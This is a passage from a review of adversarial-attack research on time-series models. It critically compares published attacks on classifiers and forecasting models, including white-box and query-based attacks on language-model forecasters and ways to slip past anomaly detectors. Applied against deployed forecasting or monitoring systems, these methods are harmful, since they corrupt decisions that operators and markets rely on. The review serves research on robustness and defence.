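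## Benchmark experiments on classifiers

Most experiments on time-series classifiers use the UCR archive, a free collection of labelled data sets from the University of California, Riverside. Each data set has a fixed split into training and test series. Most series are already rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so ε is usually measured in standard deviations.

### The first large tests

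Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a residual network, a deep convolutional model that was among the most accurate classifiers at the time, on each of the archive's 85 data sets. They then altered the test series with FGSM and with its iterated form, both at ε = 0.1. They report that FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterated form by 56.9%, but don't state whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. They are probably percentage points, because the losses on a set of beef spectra, 56.7% and 66.7%, correspond to 17 and 20 of its 30 test series.

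The opening example uses coffee spectra, which aren't strictly time series because they record measurements at successive wavelengths rather than times. An attacker could alter the spectra of Robusta beans so that the network labels them as the more valuable Arabica. FGSM cut accuracy on this data set from 100% to 50%, which is no better than chance. However, that figure counts errors in both directions, while a dishonest seller would profit only from Robusta labelled as Arabica.

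The attacks lowered accuracy on every data set except one, where the network was right only 30% of the time before the attacks. Short series were harder to attack than long ones, which agrees with the linear analysis as long as the weights don't shrink as the series grows. The attacks needed an ε of about 0.3 to succeed on the shortest series, which had 24 readings of Italian electricity demand. On recordings of engine noise, the iterated form of FGSM brought accuracy almost to zero as ε increased, while FGSM itself became less effective at large ε, probably because its single step overshot.

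Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested the altered series on a second convolutional network, trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under the iterated form. These drops were 88% and 75% as large, respectively, as those on the first network. The iterated form may have lost more of its effect because it follows the first network's gradients more closely. The study has no random-noise baseline for either network.

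### Attacks through an imitation of the classifier

Some classifiers have no gradient to follow. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new series with every training series and copies the label of the closest. It often measures closeness by dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to line two series up before comparing them. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked such a classifier through an imitation:

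1. They trained a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the classifier's labels.
2. They trained a second network, the generator, to alter series so that the student assigned them a chosen label. The generator's loss was the sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for missing the chosen label.
3. They gave the altered series to the real classifier and counted how many correct labels had become wrong.

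In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the classifier's labels and never its training data. Karim and colleagues ran the attack on 42 UCR data sets, mostly from sensors and medical recordings, and also attacked a convolutional network. In the white-box version, they trained the generator directly on the network, without a student model. For four of the data sets, the table gives the number of series that were classified correctly before each attack and incorrectly after it.

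| Data set | Network, white-box | Network, black-box | Nearest neighbour, white-box | Nearest neighbour, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine noise (FordA) | 796 | 103 | 247 | 249 |
| Fetal heartbeats (first set) | 915 | 28 | 760 | 758 |
| Chip production (Wafer) | 2,805 | 543 | 1,295 | 1,843 |
| Trace | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With direct access to the network, the white-box attack fooled it on more series than the black-box attack did in 37 of the 42 data sets. Against the nearest-neighbour classifier, the two attacks did about equally well, since both relied on a student model. Karim and colleagues contradict themselves on which classifier resisted black-box attacks better, but by their counts the network did in about three quarters of the data sets. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had suggested that research on nearest-neighbour classifiers might help with defence, but these counts give little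 support for that.

A data set counted as susceptible if a single attack succeeded, which weakens the claim that all 42 were susceptible. For Trace, choosing a different target label raised the number of successful white-box attacks on the network from 1 to 37, so the result depends heavily on that choice. The attack also penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit ε on them. On a second set of engine recordings, the black-box attack on the network had a mean squared change of 0.119. For standardised data, this is a typical change of 0.34 per reading, more than three times what Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed.

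Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, applied the same method to 18 data sets with between 2 and 28 channels and found a similar pattern. On a set of pen movements, the white-box attack made the network misclassify 706 series and the black-box attack 9, while the two attacks on the nearest-neighbour classifier each succeeded on just over 200. Two of the attacks each found no adversarial examples on one data set. On a set of cricket gestures, the black-box attack on the network succeeded once, with a mean squared change of 3.05, 15 times the next largest value for that attack.

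These counts are not a safe basis for calculating success rates. Harford and colleagues say they split each test set in half and counted successes on one half. But on two data sets they report 223 and 224 successes, more than the 150 and 185 series that half of each test set would contain.

### The sawtooth problem

A change that is small in every reading can still be obvious in a plot. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *SWAP* that the usual gradient attacks leave a sawtooth pattern of sharp peaks. With FGSM, the direction of the change often flips from one reading to the next, which makes the whole series jagged. For example, if a smooth heartbeat rises by 0.02 between two readings, and the attack adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the rise becomes a fall of 0.18.

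A perturbed value is easier to see in a time series than in an image. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by changing one pixel in a photograph and one reading in a heartbeat, both by 37.72%. The pixel is hard to find, while the altered reading is clearly visible.

Software can also detect the changes. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If it has learned only from genuine series, it rebuilds those well and altered ones badly, so a large rebuilding error can trigger an alarm. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such a detector catches more than 95% of adversarial series in some tasks. The paper's explanation is that genuine series vary in only a limited number of ways. For example, a heartbeat can be faster or slower, or taller or flatter, but its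 readings can't change independently of one another, as they do under most perturbations.

The attack succeeds much less often when the perturbation is small enough to evade the detector. On UWave, a data set of hand gestures, Ding and colleagues found that the perturbation's Euclidean norm had to stay below 0.08 to avoid detection. When they constrained the norm, the success rate dropped from 48.7% to 18.5%.

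Another remedy is to smooth the perturbation. Dong and colleagues tested an attack by Pialla and colleagues (2022) that penalises both the overall size of the change and differences between the changes to neighbouring readings. Adding these penalties reduced the average distance between the original and altered series from 1.25 to 0.57, but also lowered the success rate from 44.5% to 32.4%.

### Changing only a few readings

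An attacker who changes fewer readings can change each one more without increasing the total size of the perturbation. For a fixed Euclidean size, an attack on one reading in 50 can change each of those readings about 7 times (the square root of 50) as much as an attack on all the readings. Ding and colleagues overstate this factor, calculating it as about 50. A factor of 7 is still a considerable advantage if the attacker can find the readings that matter.

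Testing every reading separately would take too many queries, so Ding and colleagues test whole stretches of the series first. They divide the series into a few long stretches, raise all the values in one stretch slightly, and measure how much the classifier's output changes. They keep the stretches that change the output most, divide those again, and continue down to single readings. In a series of 1,024 readings, halving at each round finds one influential reading in 10 rounds, with 20 tests instead of 1,024. The search can miss neighbouring readings with strong but opposite effects, because raising them together hardly changes the output.

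On UWave, with a recurrent network as the target, the attack had a success rate of 27.3%, compared with 19.3% for existing black-box methods, and a detection rate of 6.8%, compared with 90.9%. If the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often, about 25 of every 100 attempts fool both the classifier and the detector, up from about 2. Nearly three quarters of attempts still fail to fool the classifier. A detector that checks for isolated readings out of line with their neighbours might do better than an autoencoder, which evaluates the series as a whole.

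The same experiments cast doubt on whether attacks transfer between models. An attack computed on a substitute model succeeded in only 2.3% of cases on UWave. Wang and colleagues measured a 19.5% success rate for transfer attacks on recurrent networks, the lowest of the ten methods they compared. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found good transfer between two convolutional networks trained on the same data, which is probably close to the best case. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture or training data should expect a much lower success rate.

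*Attack based on data* (2023) describes a way to choose which readings to change with few queries or even one. For each position in a data set, such as the 35th reading of every heartbeat, the method computes the mean, the standard deviation, the number of peaks and valleys, and two measures of the distribution's shape across all the series. A model then uses these statistics to predict how sensitive classifiers are to a change at that position. The sensitive positions usually lie at the crests and valleys of the curve, and networks with different structures share some of them. The method relies on the archive's consistent format, in which the 35th reading falls at a similar point in every heartbeat. A continuous recording would not guarantee this.

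### Aiming for the second-ranked label

Dong and colleagues reduce the change to the series differently, by choosing which wrong label to target. The attack they started from picks one of the other labels at random and tries to raise its probability towards 1. If the classifier gives that label a very low probability, the series has to change a lot. Their method, SWAP, targets the label the classifier ranks second and raises its probability just enough to rank it first.

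Suppose a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. SWAP adds the top two to get 0.95, then assigns 48% of this sum to the first label and 52% to the second. The target probabilities are therefore 0.456, 0.494 and 0.05. The attack then adjusts the series step by step until the classifier's output is close to these values.

Dong and colleagues compared seven attacks on InceptionTime, a widely used convolutional classifier. They used the 128 data sets in the archive's 2018 edition and limited each change to 0.1. They averaged the distance over successful attacks only.

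| Attack | Success rate | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 1.98 |
| Iterated FGSM | 43.5% | 1.13 |
| Random label | 44.5% | 1.25 |
| Random label, size penalty | 37.4% | 0.63 |
| Random label, size and smoothness penalties | 32.4% | 0.57 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 0.77 |
| SWAP, size penalty | 52.3% | 0.54 |

With the size penalty, SWAP has the smallest average distance and nearly the highest success rate. Its low distance is more notable because averaging over successes only normally favors attacks that rarely succeed, by excluding their high-distance failures. The "18% increase" in success that Dong and colleagues report is relative to FGSM's 45.2% and equals 8 percentage points.

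The baselines may be poorly tuned, however, which would make SWAP's lead look larger than it is. The iterated form of FGSM did slightly worse than FGSM here, although it had 1,000 steps and the same limit. In tests by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, it did much better than FGSM at that limit. On data sets with only two labels, the random label and the second-ranked label are the same, so any gain there must come from the milder target probabilities.

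Dong and colleagues judge detectability by distance and by looking at plots, without running a detector. SWAP also has a weakness, which is that it leaves the classifier's top two classes with nearly equal scores (0.494 and 0.456 in the example). An operator who sends uncertain cases to a person for review would catch many of these attacks from the scores alone.

### Starting from the classifier's own mistakes

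Wang and colleagues argue that the smallest change isn't always the hardest to notice. An altered series can be very close to its original and still look more like the class it now resembles. They therefore measure its position relative to both classes with what they call the camouflage coefficient:

C = (distance to the true class's centre / spread of the true class) / (distance to the wrong class's centre / spread of the wrong class)

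A class's centre is the average of its series, and its spread is their average distance from that centre. If an altered series is 3 units from its own centre and 4 from the other, and both spreads are 2, C is 0.75. When C is above 1, the series is relatively closer to the wrong class, so the classifier's "error" is no longer surprising. The same concern led Belkhouja and Doppa to limit summary statistics instead of individual values.

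TSFool is an attack designed for recurrent networks. It looks for a series that the network mislabels even though the series lies well inside its true class. It then takes the nearest correctly labelled series from that class and gradually blends it with the mislabelled one, stopping just before the label changes. Adding a little random noise then changes the label. The perturbation therefore follows the difference between two genuine series, which should make it less jagged than one built from gradient signs.

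On ten UCR data sets, TSFool succeeded in 87.8% of attempts with a coefficient of 0.81. FGSM succeeded in 72.1% with a coefficient of 1.08, so its altered series were on average closer to the wrong class. TSFool changed the series by 4.6% of the range of values in the data, and FGSM by 37.1%. Because these sizes differ so much, the success rates are weak evidence of which attack would do better if both were limited to the same size of change. The Boundary Attack, which searches along the boundary between two labels using only queries, succeeded in 79.0% of attempts with a smaller change of 3.0%, but it took about 9 seconds per series, compared with 0.02 for TSFool.

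TSFool also selects which test series to alter, whereas the other attacks had to alter whatever series they were given. It picks series near one of the network's existing mistakes, so it cannot work if there are none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and report that an extended version without the restriction stays competitive. They also tested TSFool against four anomaly detectors, again with results in its favour, and ran studies with 65 volunteers to check that the coefficient reflects what people notice. The coefficient is less useful for ranking the methods, since only TSFool was designed to lower it.

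### Trained generators

Iterated attacks compute a new gradient at every step for every series. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, published in August 2026, move this work into a training phase, as Karim and colleagues had done. A generator network G learns to output a perturbation for any series x:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The tanh function limits each output to the range from −1 to 1, so no reading changes by more than ε. Training adjusts the generator until the target classifier, which stays fixed, gives the opposite label. After that, an attack takes one pass through the generator, or several in an iterated version.

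Only the final stage of this attack is black-box, although Baronov and colleagues describe the whole attack that way. Training the generator requires the target's gradients at every step. A second version needs less access because it runs an iterated gradient attack once over the training data, then trains the generator to copy the perturbations. That first attack still has to be run on the target or on a substitute. Baronov and colleagues also report that the attack remains effective when the generator and the target have different architectures. This is useful for generator design, but it doesn't show that a generator trained against one classifier will fool another it wasn't trained against.

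The attack was tested on three data sets with two labels each: household electricity use (PowerCons), hand movements (GunPoint) and food spectra (Strawberry). The table gives the percentage of test series whose label changed.

| Data set | Target network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Generator, one pass | Generator, several passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | Recurrent | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
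| PowerCons | Transformer | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | Convolutional | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | Recurrent | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | Transformer | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | Convolutional | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry | Recurrent | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry | Transformer | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry | Convolutional | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

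The iterated gradient attack beats the generator in six of the nine cases. One of the generator's three wins is by less than two series out of 370. Another, on PowerCons with the recurrent network, came when the iterated attack evidently failed, since it did much worse than plain FGSM. The generator's figures also come from whichever of several architectures did best on the test series in each case, so they are somewhat better than an attacker could expect. The generator's real advantage is its speed once trained.

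The trained one-pass generator has no advantage in stealth. The tests used an ε between 0.3 and 0.4, three to four times the limit in the study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. When attacking with the trained generator, Baronov and colleagues also replace tanh with the sign function, so every reading moves up or down by exactly ε, as in FGSM. They report visible artefacts. The generator's perturbation is smoother than the iterated attack's in some plots and more conspicuous in others.

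For future work, they suggest adding a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered series from genuine ones, and cite earlier work on concealed attacks by Sokerin and colleagues (2025). The attacker then looks for perturbations that cause the classifier to make errors while the discriminator still classifies the series as genuine. This addresses the sawtooth directly, because the discriminator would quickly learn to recognise it. But success against the attacker's own discriminator is weak evidence of stealth, because the defender may use a different detector trained on other data. A fair test has to include a detector that was not used in training the attack.

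### Training classifiers on altered series

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered series with their correct labels to the training data. Karim et al. and Harford et al. recommend it but do not test it. Results on images from Goodfellow et al. suggest that it would help against the attack used to alter the training series.

It is less clear whether training on FGSM series would help against other attacks. The classifier can learn to ignore a sawtooth of fixed height, but this gives it little practice with three altered crests or a blend of two genuine heartbeats. Training on several kinds of attack would test the defence better. Making ε too large is also risky. If the altered series really do look more like the other class, as the average coefficient of 1.08 for FGSM suggests, training on them teaches the classifier wrong labels.

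### Limits of archive data

Many of the archive's data sets are small. GunPoint has 50 training series and 150 test series. At a success rate of about 80%, sampling error alone gives a margin of roughly 6 percentage points either way, so the gap of 4.7 points between the iterated attack and the best generator on GunPoint's recurrent network could easily be due to chance. In the multivariate collection that Harford and colleagues used, the atrial fibrillation data set has only 15 test series, so each one accounts for almost 7 percentage points. Averages over 85 or 128 data sets are much steadier, but they mix very different tasks, and the network on the smallest set may have learned little worth attacking.

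The series in the archive are also complete before the attack begins, so an attacker can read a whole heartbeat before deciding how to alter its start. Karim and colleagues note that a trained generator is fast enough for small portable devices, but a generator trained on whole series would still have to wait for the sensor's last reading. By then a live system may have stored or acted on the earlier readings. A continuous recording also has no fixed starting point, so the attacker can't count on a crest arriving at position 35.

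The largest gap in archive experiments is that they count an attack as a success as soon as the label changes, without checking the altered numbers against anything outside the file. In the coffee example, a buyer who doubts the result can measure the beans again. Spectrometers also usually blur neighbouring wavelengths together, so an alternating pattern at the finest scale would look wrong to anyone who knows the instrument. With the electricity data, an attacker might get a kettle classified as a toaster, but the household's main meter would still record the power that the kettle drew.

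## Benchmark experiments on forecasting models

Forecasting models predict values rather than class labels, so experiments measure how much an attack increases the error or how close the forecast comes to a curve the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing six time-series foundation models against the same attacks. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, dated May 2025.

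### Six foundation models under attack

The six models differ in ways that affect the attacks. TimesFM, TimeMoE and Chronos generate a forecast piece by piece and feed each piece back in as input, while UniTS, Moirai and TabPFN-TS produce the whole forecast at once. TimeMoE sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, so a tiny change to a reading usually has no effect, and an attacker has no gradient to follow.

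Zhang and colleagues used the officially released versions without further training. These models are appealing because users can do the same. This makes white-box attacks more realistic than usual, because if a company runs a public model unchanged, an attacker can download the same weights.

The data came from eight collections in a public benchmark: solar power, electricity use, transformer readings, Seattle road traffic, web-service records, weather in the German city of Jena, US births and retail sales. The models read 128 steps and forecast the next 48, or fewer for births and sales. Some of the samples are small; the births data, for example, consist of one series, which supplied 36 test windows.

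The gradient attack was PGD with 300 steps. The main query attack, SimBA, is a form of random search. Both ran at every combination of four amplitude bounds (ε) and four rates (r), each set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table gives the relative error deviation (RED), averaged over the sixteen combinations and then over the eight data sets, with the lowest and highest data-set averages in brackets. A RED of 1 means the error doubled.

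| Model | Gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.24 (0.96 to 3.99) |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.37 to 1.60) |
| UniTS | 0.47 (0.06 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| Moirai | 0.92 (0.31 to 1.63) | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| Chronos | not run | 0.43 (0.05 to 1.11) |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 1.35 (0.52 to 2.50) |

The gradient attack increases TimesFM's error far more than that of the other models, a result Zhang and colleagues call surprising but don't explain. Their error measure divides the total absolute error by the total of the true values, so a model that always forecasts zero scores exactly 1. On the solar data, TimesFM scored 0.36 before the attack. A RED of 48.8 means it scored about 18 afterwards, so its average error was about 18 times the average solar output. Any operator who compares forecasts with the capacity of the panels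 would notice. By the same calculation, the error on the births data rises from about 2% to about 60%, which is less absurd but still serious.

The measure also casts doubt on some of the other results. On the web-service data, five of the six models scored above 1 before any attack, so they were already worse than a constant forecast of zero, and there is little value in knowing how much further an attack can degrade them.

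TimeMoE was the most robust model against PGD, the gradient attack, but the query attack did more damage to it on all eight data sets. A general weakness in how Zhang and colleagues ran PGD can't explain this, because PGD did more damage than the query attack on every data set for TimesFM and UniTS and on seven of eight for Moirai. TimeMoE's switching between sub-networks probably blocks the gradient, which makes the model harder to attack with PGD but no less sensitive to changes in its input. When each model is scored by the more damaging attack on each data set, UniTS is more robust than TimeMoE, at 0.47 against 0.77.

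The same caution applies to Chronos's average of 0.43, which looks good but comes only from the query attack. A white-box attacker could replace the binning step with a smooth approximation and compute gradients through that. This study doesn't show how Chronos would hold up against such an attack.

Zhang and colleagues attribute UniTS's resistance to its training on several tasks at once, and TabPFN-TS's fragility to a core that was not originally trained on time series. Either explanation could be right, but the six models differ in architecture, size, training data and output format, so the experiment can't isolate one cause. UniTS also did poorly on the sales data, where PGD more than doubled its error, a worse result than Moirai's.

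Their claim that accurate models tend to be more vulnerable has little support in their own tables. TimesFM had the lowest average error before the attacks, but UniTS came second and resisted best. TabPFN-TS had the highest error and was the second most vulnerable to queries. (The clean scores for TabPFN-TS and Moirai may contain a mistake, as the mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error are identical on every data set, which happens only if all the errors are the same size.)

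### Whether the changes were small

Zhang and colleagues describe their perturbations as minimal, but they multiply ε by the variance of the window, so whether the perturbations are minimal depends on how the data were scaled. They apply the perturbations to the raw inputs and mention no standardisation beforehand.

The United States has about 10,000 births a day. If the standard deviation is 1,000, the variance is a million, and the smallest bound, taken literally, allows a change of 250,000 births in a single day. Yet each PGD step moves a reading by 0.05, so 300 steps can move it by at most 15 births. The software probably rescaled either the data or the step size, though the paper doesn't say so.

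If each window did have a variance of one, the bounds would run from a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one. The smallest is two and a half times the bound that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used for classifiers. The largest, at r = 1, lets the attacker move every reading by a standard deviation. For room temperatures with a standard deviation of 2 °C, that is up to 2 °C on each of 128 readings, which is not subtle. The plots illustrating the attacks go as far as ε = 5.

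Budgets of this size would hurt even a stable forecaster. If a forecaster averages its window, its forecast moves by r·ε when the attacker raises a share r of the readings by ε. This shift averages 0.39 standard deviations over the sixteen budgets, so if the forecaster's normal error is 0.4 standard deviations, its RED can reach about 1. A forecaster that repeats the latest reading moves by the full ε, or 0.63 on average, and with the same normal error its RED can reach about 1.6. The scores of TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai lie within this range, so their errors may be little worse than false readings should be expected to cause. TimesFM's scores are far above the range and are the study's most important finding.

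If the windows did not have unit variance, comparisons between data sets are unreliable, because the same ε could equal a different number of standard deviations in each. Comparisons between models on one data set still hold, because the budget was the same for every model.

The choice between relative and absolute measures of damage matters nearly as much. Zhang and colleagues observe that Moirai stays stable on the births data under the query attack but degrades badly on the web-service data. Their plots show absolute error, whereas the average RED is 0.39 on both datasets. The clean error is about 0.03 on births and 1.19 on the web-service data, so the same relative damage looks much smaller in the births plot.

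### Steering the forecast

In the targeted experiments, the attacker tried to halve the forecast, double it, flip it or add a steady drift. RED here is the share of the distance to the target that the attack closed.

| Model and attack | Flip | Halve | Double | Slow drift | Faster drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, gradient | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Moirai, gradient | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
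| TimeMoE, gradient | 0.23 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| TimeMoE, query | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UniTS, gradient | 0.45 | −0.76 | −0.01 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| TabPFN-TS, query | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Chronos, query | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Attackers can move the forecasts of TimesFM, Moirai and TabPFN-TS much of the way towards a chosen target. They can do the same to TimeMoE, but only with query-based attacks, which is further evidence that its gradients are misleading. Attacks mostly failed to steer UniTS and Chronos, so the paper's general claim that attackers can induce targeted behaviour is too strong.

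The attacks did much worse when the target shifted only part of the forecast. For an offset in the last quarter of the horizon, PGD scored 0.29 on TimesFM, −3.8 on TimeMoE and −6.2 on UniTS. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models smooth over local changes, but some of the difference must come from how the score is calculated. If the target adds 1 to a quarter of the steps, the clean forecast starts 0.25 away from it on average. An attack that matches the target exactly in that quarter but disturbs the other steps by 0.5 ends 0.375 away, for a RED of −0.5. An offset over the whole horizon leaves no other steps to disturb. The scores do improve when the offset covers half the horizon, to −2.6 for UniTS.

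Negative scores are odd because an attacker who changes nothing gets zero, so a competent attack would return the original series if it found nothing better. SimBA is supposed to keep only changes that bring the forecast closer to the target, yet it scored −5.1 on UniTS for the same offset. Random sampling could explain small losses on Chronos, but UniTS gives a single forecast for each input. Perhaps the attack optimised a different measure of distance from the one in the table. With or without an explanation, these scores are poor evidence that the models resist local steering.

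Targeted attacks also saturated. Beyond a certain budget, increasing ε or r brought the forecast no closer to the target and sometimes moved it further away. Zhang and colleagues call this oversteering. It is a flaw in the attack method, since an attacker can always use less than the full budget. The best possible attack with ε = 1 is therefore at least as effective as the best one with ε = 0.5.

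### Position, context length and model size

Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient at every step of the window to find the most sensitive part, and marked the 25 steps where it was largest. These clustered at the end, next to the forecast. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, whatever the data, perhaps because it processes its input in blocks. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a large change to an early reading may still do harm. But the clustering fits the linear analysis and explains why a modest r can do so much damage. The attack at r = 0.25 covers the latest 32 readings, and each further quarter adds readings that generally affect the forecast less.

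Longer input windows made clean forecasts more accurate and attacks more damaging. With PGD at ε = 0.5 and r = 0.5, extending the window from 128 to 512 steps raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. But r is the fraction of the window that is altered, so the attacker changed 64 readings in the short window and 256 in the long one. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a longer window from that of four times as many altered readings. An attacker who controls a sensor for only the last few hours can't alter more readings when the window is longer, so a test with a fixed number of altered steps would be more informative about that case.

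The gradient attack generally did more damage to larger models, but the evidence is thin. It comes from four model families, three of them with only two sizes, and TimesFM was an exception, as its 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger version's poor accuracy on unperturbed data. Under the query attack, size made no consistent difference, even though that test covered a much wider range of sizes, with five versions of Chronos from 8 million to 710 million parameters. Larger models may have more weak directions that only a gradient can find, but the data are too few to settle this.

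Attacks mostly did less relative damage to longer forecasts, presumably because those have larger errors even without an attack. Moirai was the exception. The short forecasts also used 128 input steps and the longer ones 256, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecast length.

Among the query attacks, SimBA did best when its trial changes were wavelets, which raise or lower a whole stretch of readings or push one half of it up and the other half down. Changing one reading at a time came next, and smooth waves across the whole window did worst. Wavelets may have done best because, unlike the waves, they can concentrate on the sensitive end of the window. The weakest attack of all was ZOO, which estimates the gradient one reading at a time. Its 500 queries allowed only one full update on a 128-step window, so this result is weak evidence of how well an attacker with more queries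 could do.

### Forecasters built on language models

The six-model study has no random-noise baseline. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, include one. They attacked three kinds of forecaster:

- LLMTime writes the readings out as text and has a general language model continue the sequence. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral, all of them now several generations old.
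- TimeLLM converts a series into a form that a language model can process and adds a prompt. The version in the tests used GPT-2, with fine-tuning on 10% of each data set.
- TimeGPT learned from time series alone and is a language model only in a loose sense.

For comparison, the experiments included two smaller forecasters, iTransformer and TimesNet, which were trained on the whole of each data set. Every model took 96 time steps as input and forecast 48. The five data sets covered two electricity transformers, Istanbul traffic, weather and exchange rates.

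The attacker can send queries but knows neither the model's internals nor the future values. To get by without the future, the attacker chooses a target that doesn't depend on it, namely white noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the input. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Query the model with the clean window and measure how far the forecast is from the noise target.
2. Add a small random pattern to the window, query again and measure the distance again.
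3. Divide the change in distance by each entry of the random pattern, to get a rough gradient.
4. Keep only the signs of that gradient and move every reading by the full ε, set at 2% of the data set's mean.

Step 3 divides the change in distance by the random pattern. Because that change is a single number, the resulting signs either all match the pattern's or all oppose them, so the attack as printed only chooses between a random pattern and its negative. Either one would shift a linear forecaster's prediction by the same amount, so the attacker gains only the choice of direction. The printed formula also adds the result where it should subtract it to approach the target, presumably by mistake.

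This makes the comparison with noise of equal strength especially useful. The table shows the increase in mean absolute error, averaged over the five data sets.

| Forecaster | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 6% | 26% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 11% | 30% |
| LLMTime with LLaMa 2 | 6% | 12% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 8% | 13% |
| TimeLLM | 7% | 33% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 25% |
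| iTransformer | 6% | 10% |
| TimesNet | 1% | 4% |

The attack did more damage than noise in 37 of the 40 pairings of model and data set. The margin varied widely between models. On average, noise did about an eighth as much damage as the attack to TimeGPT, but more than half as much to Mistral. The effect also varied by data set. The attack raised TimeGPT's error by 65% on weather and 51% on exchange rates, but by 5% or less on the other three.

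Small differences in these results are probably due to chance. Random noise slightly improved the forecast in five of the 40 pairings, by as much as 8% for GPT-3.5 on one of the transformers. Language models usually sample their output at random, so two runs on the same input can differ, and the table gives no margins of error.

Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than the others. The averages support this, though LLaMa 2 and iTransformer are nearly level. However, the two smaller models had trained on the data sets used in the test, while LLMTime and TimeGPT had not and TimeLLM had seen only a tenth of each. Familiarity with the data may therefore contribute as much to a model's robustness as its design does. Separating the two effects would require attacking a small model on data it had never seen.

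A 2% limit is far tighter than the budgets in the six-model study, but a 2% change is easier to notice in some data than in others. In a temperature record, a jagged 2% change might pass for sensor error. Major currencies seldom move by even 1% in a day, so changing an exchange rate by +2% one day and −2% the next adds an unusually large jump of about 4%. The exchange-rate results are among the largest, but a simple check on daily moves would probably catch many of those attacks.

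For defence, Liu and colleagues recommend filtering the input or screening it for anomalies, because adversarial training of such large models would require too many resources. They leave testing both methods to later work. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) addresses the problem in virtual power plants, which pool many small energy sources and trade their output. False meter readings could distort local forecasts and lead to bad market decisions. The paper studies TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM, the same model families that the 2025 attacks covered. New versions of these models need new tests. For example, Google has since released TimesFM 2.5, and the extreme scores of the earlier 200-million-parameter version may not carry over to it.

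### Attacks in the frequency domain

Any series of n readings can also be written as a sum of regular waves:

x(t) = Σ A(k) · cos(2πkt/n + φ(k))

k is the number of times a wave repeats within the window. A(k) is the wave's magnitude, and φ(k) is its phase, which sets when it peaks. In a 96-hour window, the daily cycle is k = 4. A sawtooth that switches direction at every reading has the highest frequency, k = 48, and a slow trend consists mainly of the lowest frequencies.

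This description is useful to an attacker because a small change to it alters the whole curve in an orderly way, though the size of the effect varies. Suppose a temperature swings 5 °C either side of its average each day. Delaying that cycle by an hour changes no reading by more than 1.3 °C and keeps the curve smooth. A forecasting model that continues the cycle will then also be an hour late.

*Fre-CW* uses frequencies to steer a white-box attack. It starts from a method that Carlini and Wagner devised for images, which adjusts the altered input directly to reduce a loss instead of following gradient signs. The loss has a part for ordinary values and a part for frequencies:

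L_time = ‖δ‖₂ + MSE(f(x + δ), y′)

L_freq = |F(x + δ) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + δ)) − F(y′)|

where δ is the perturbation, f the forecaster, y′ the target curve, MSE the mean squared error and F the conversion to frequencies. Each part penalises changes to the input as well as distance from the target. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the two. The argument for including frequencies is that forecasters learn trends and seasons well and neglect rapid variation. An attacker can exploit the neglected frequencies, but adding them blindly would make the series visibly rough, so the loss also keeps the input's frequencies near their original values.

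The experiments tested attacks on two forecasters, the transformer PatchTST and the simple linear model DLinear, using six data sets, with ε = 0.25 on standardised data and forecasts of 96 steps. Against PatchTST, PGD closed 25% of the distance to the target on average, the Carlini–Wagner method 35% and *Fre-CW* 39%. Against DLinear, the figures were 27%, 33% and 36%. Most of the improvement over PGD therefore came from the better optimiser, and the frequency loss added three or four percentage points. This extra gain was largest at moderate values of ε. The linear model was about as easy to steer as the transformer, which shows that the weakness isn't limited to deep networks.

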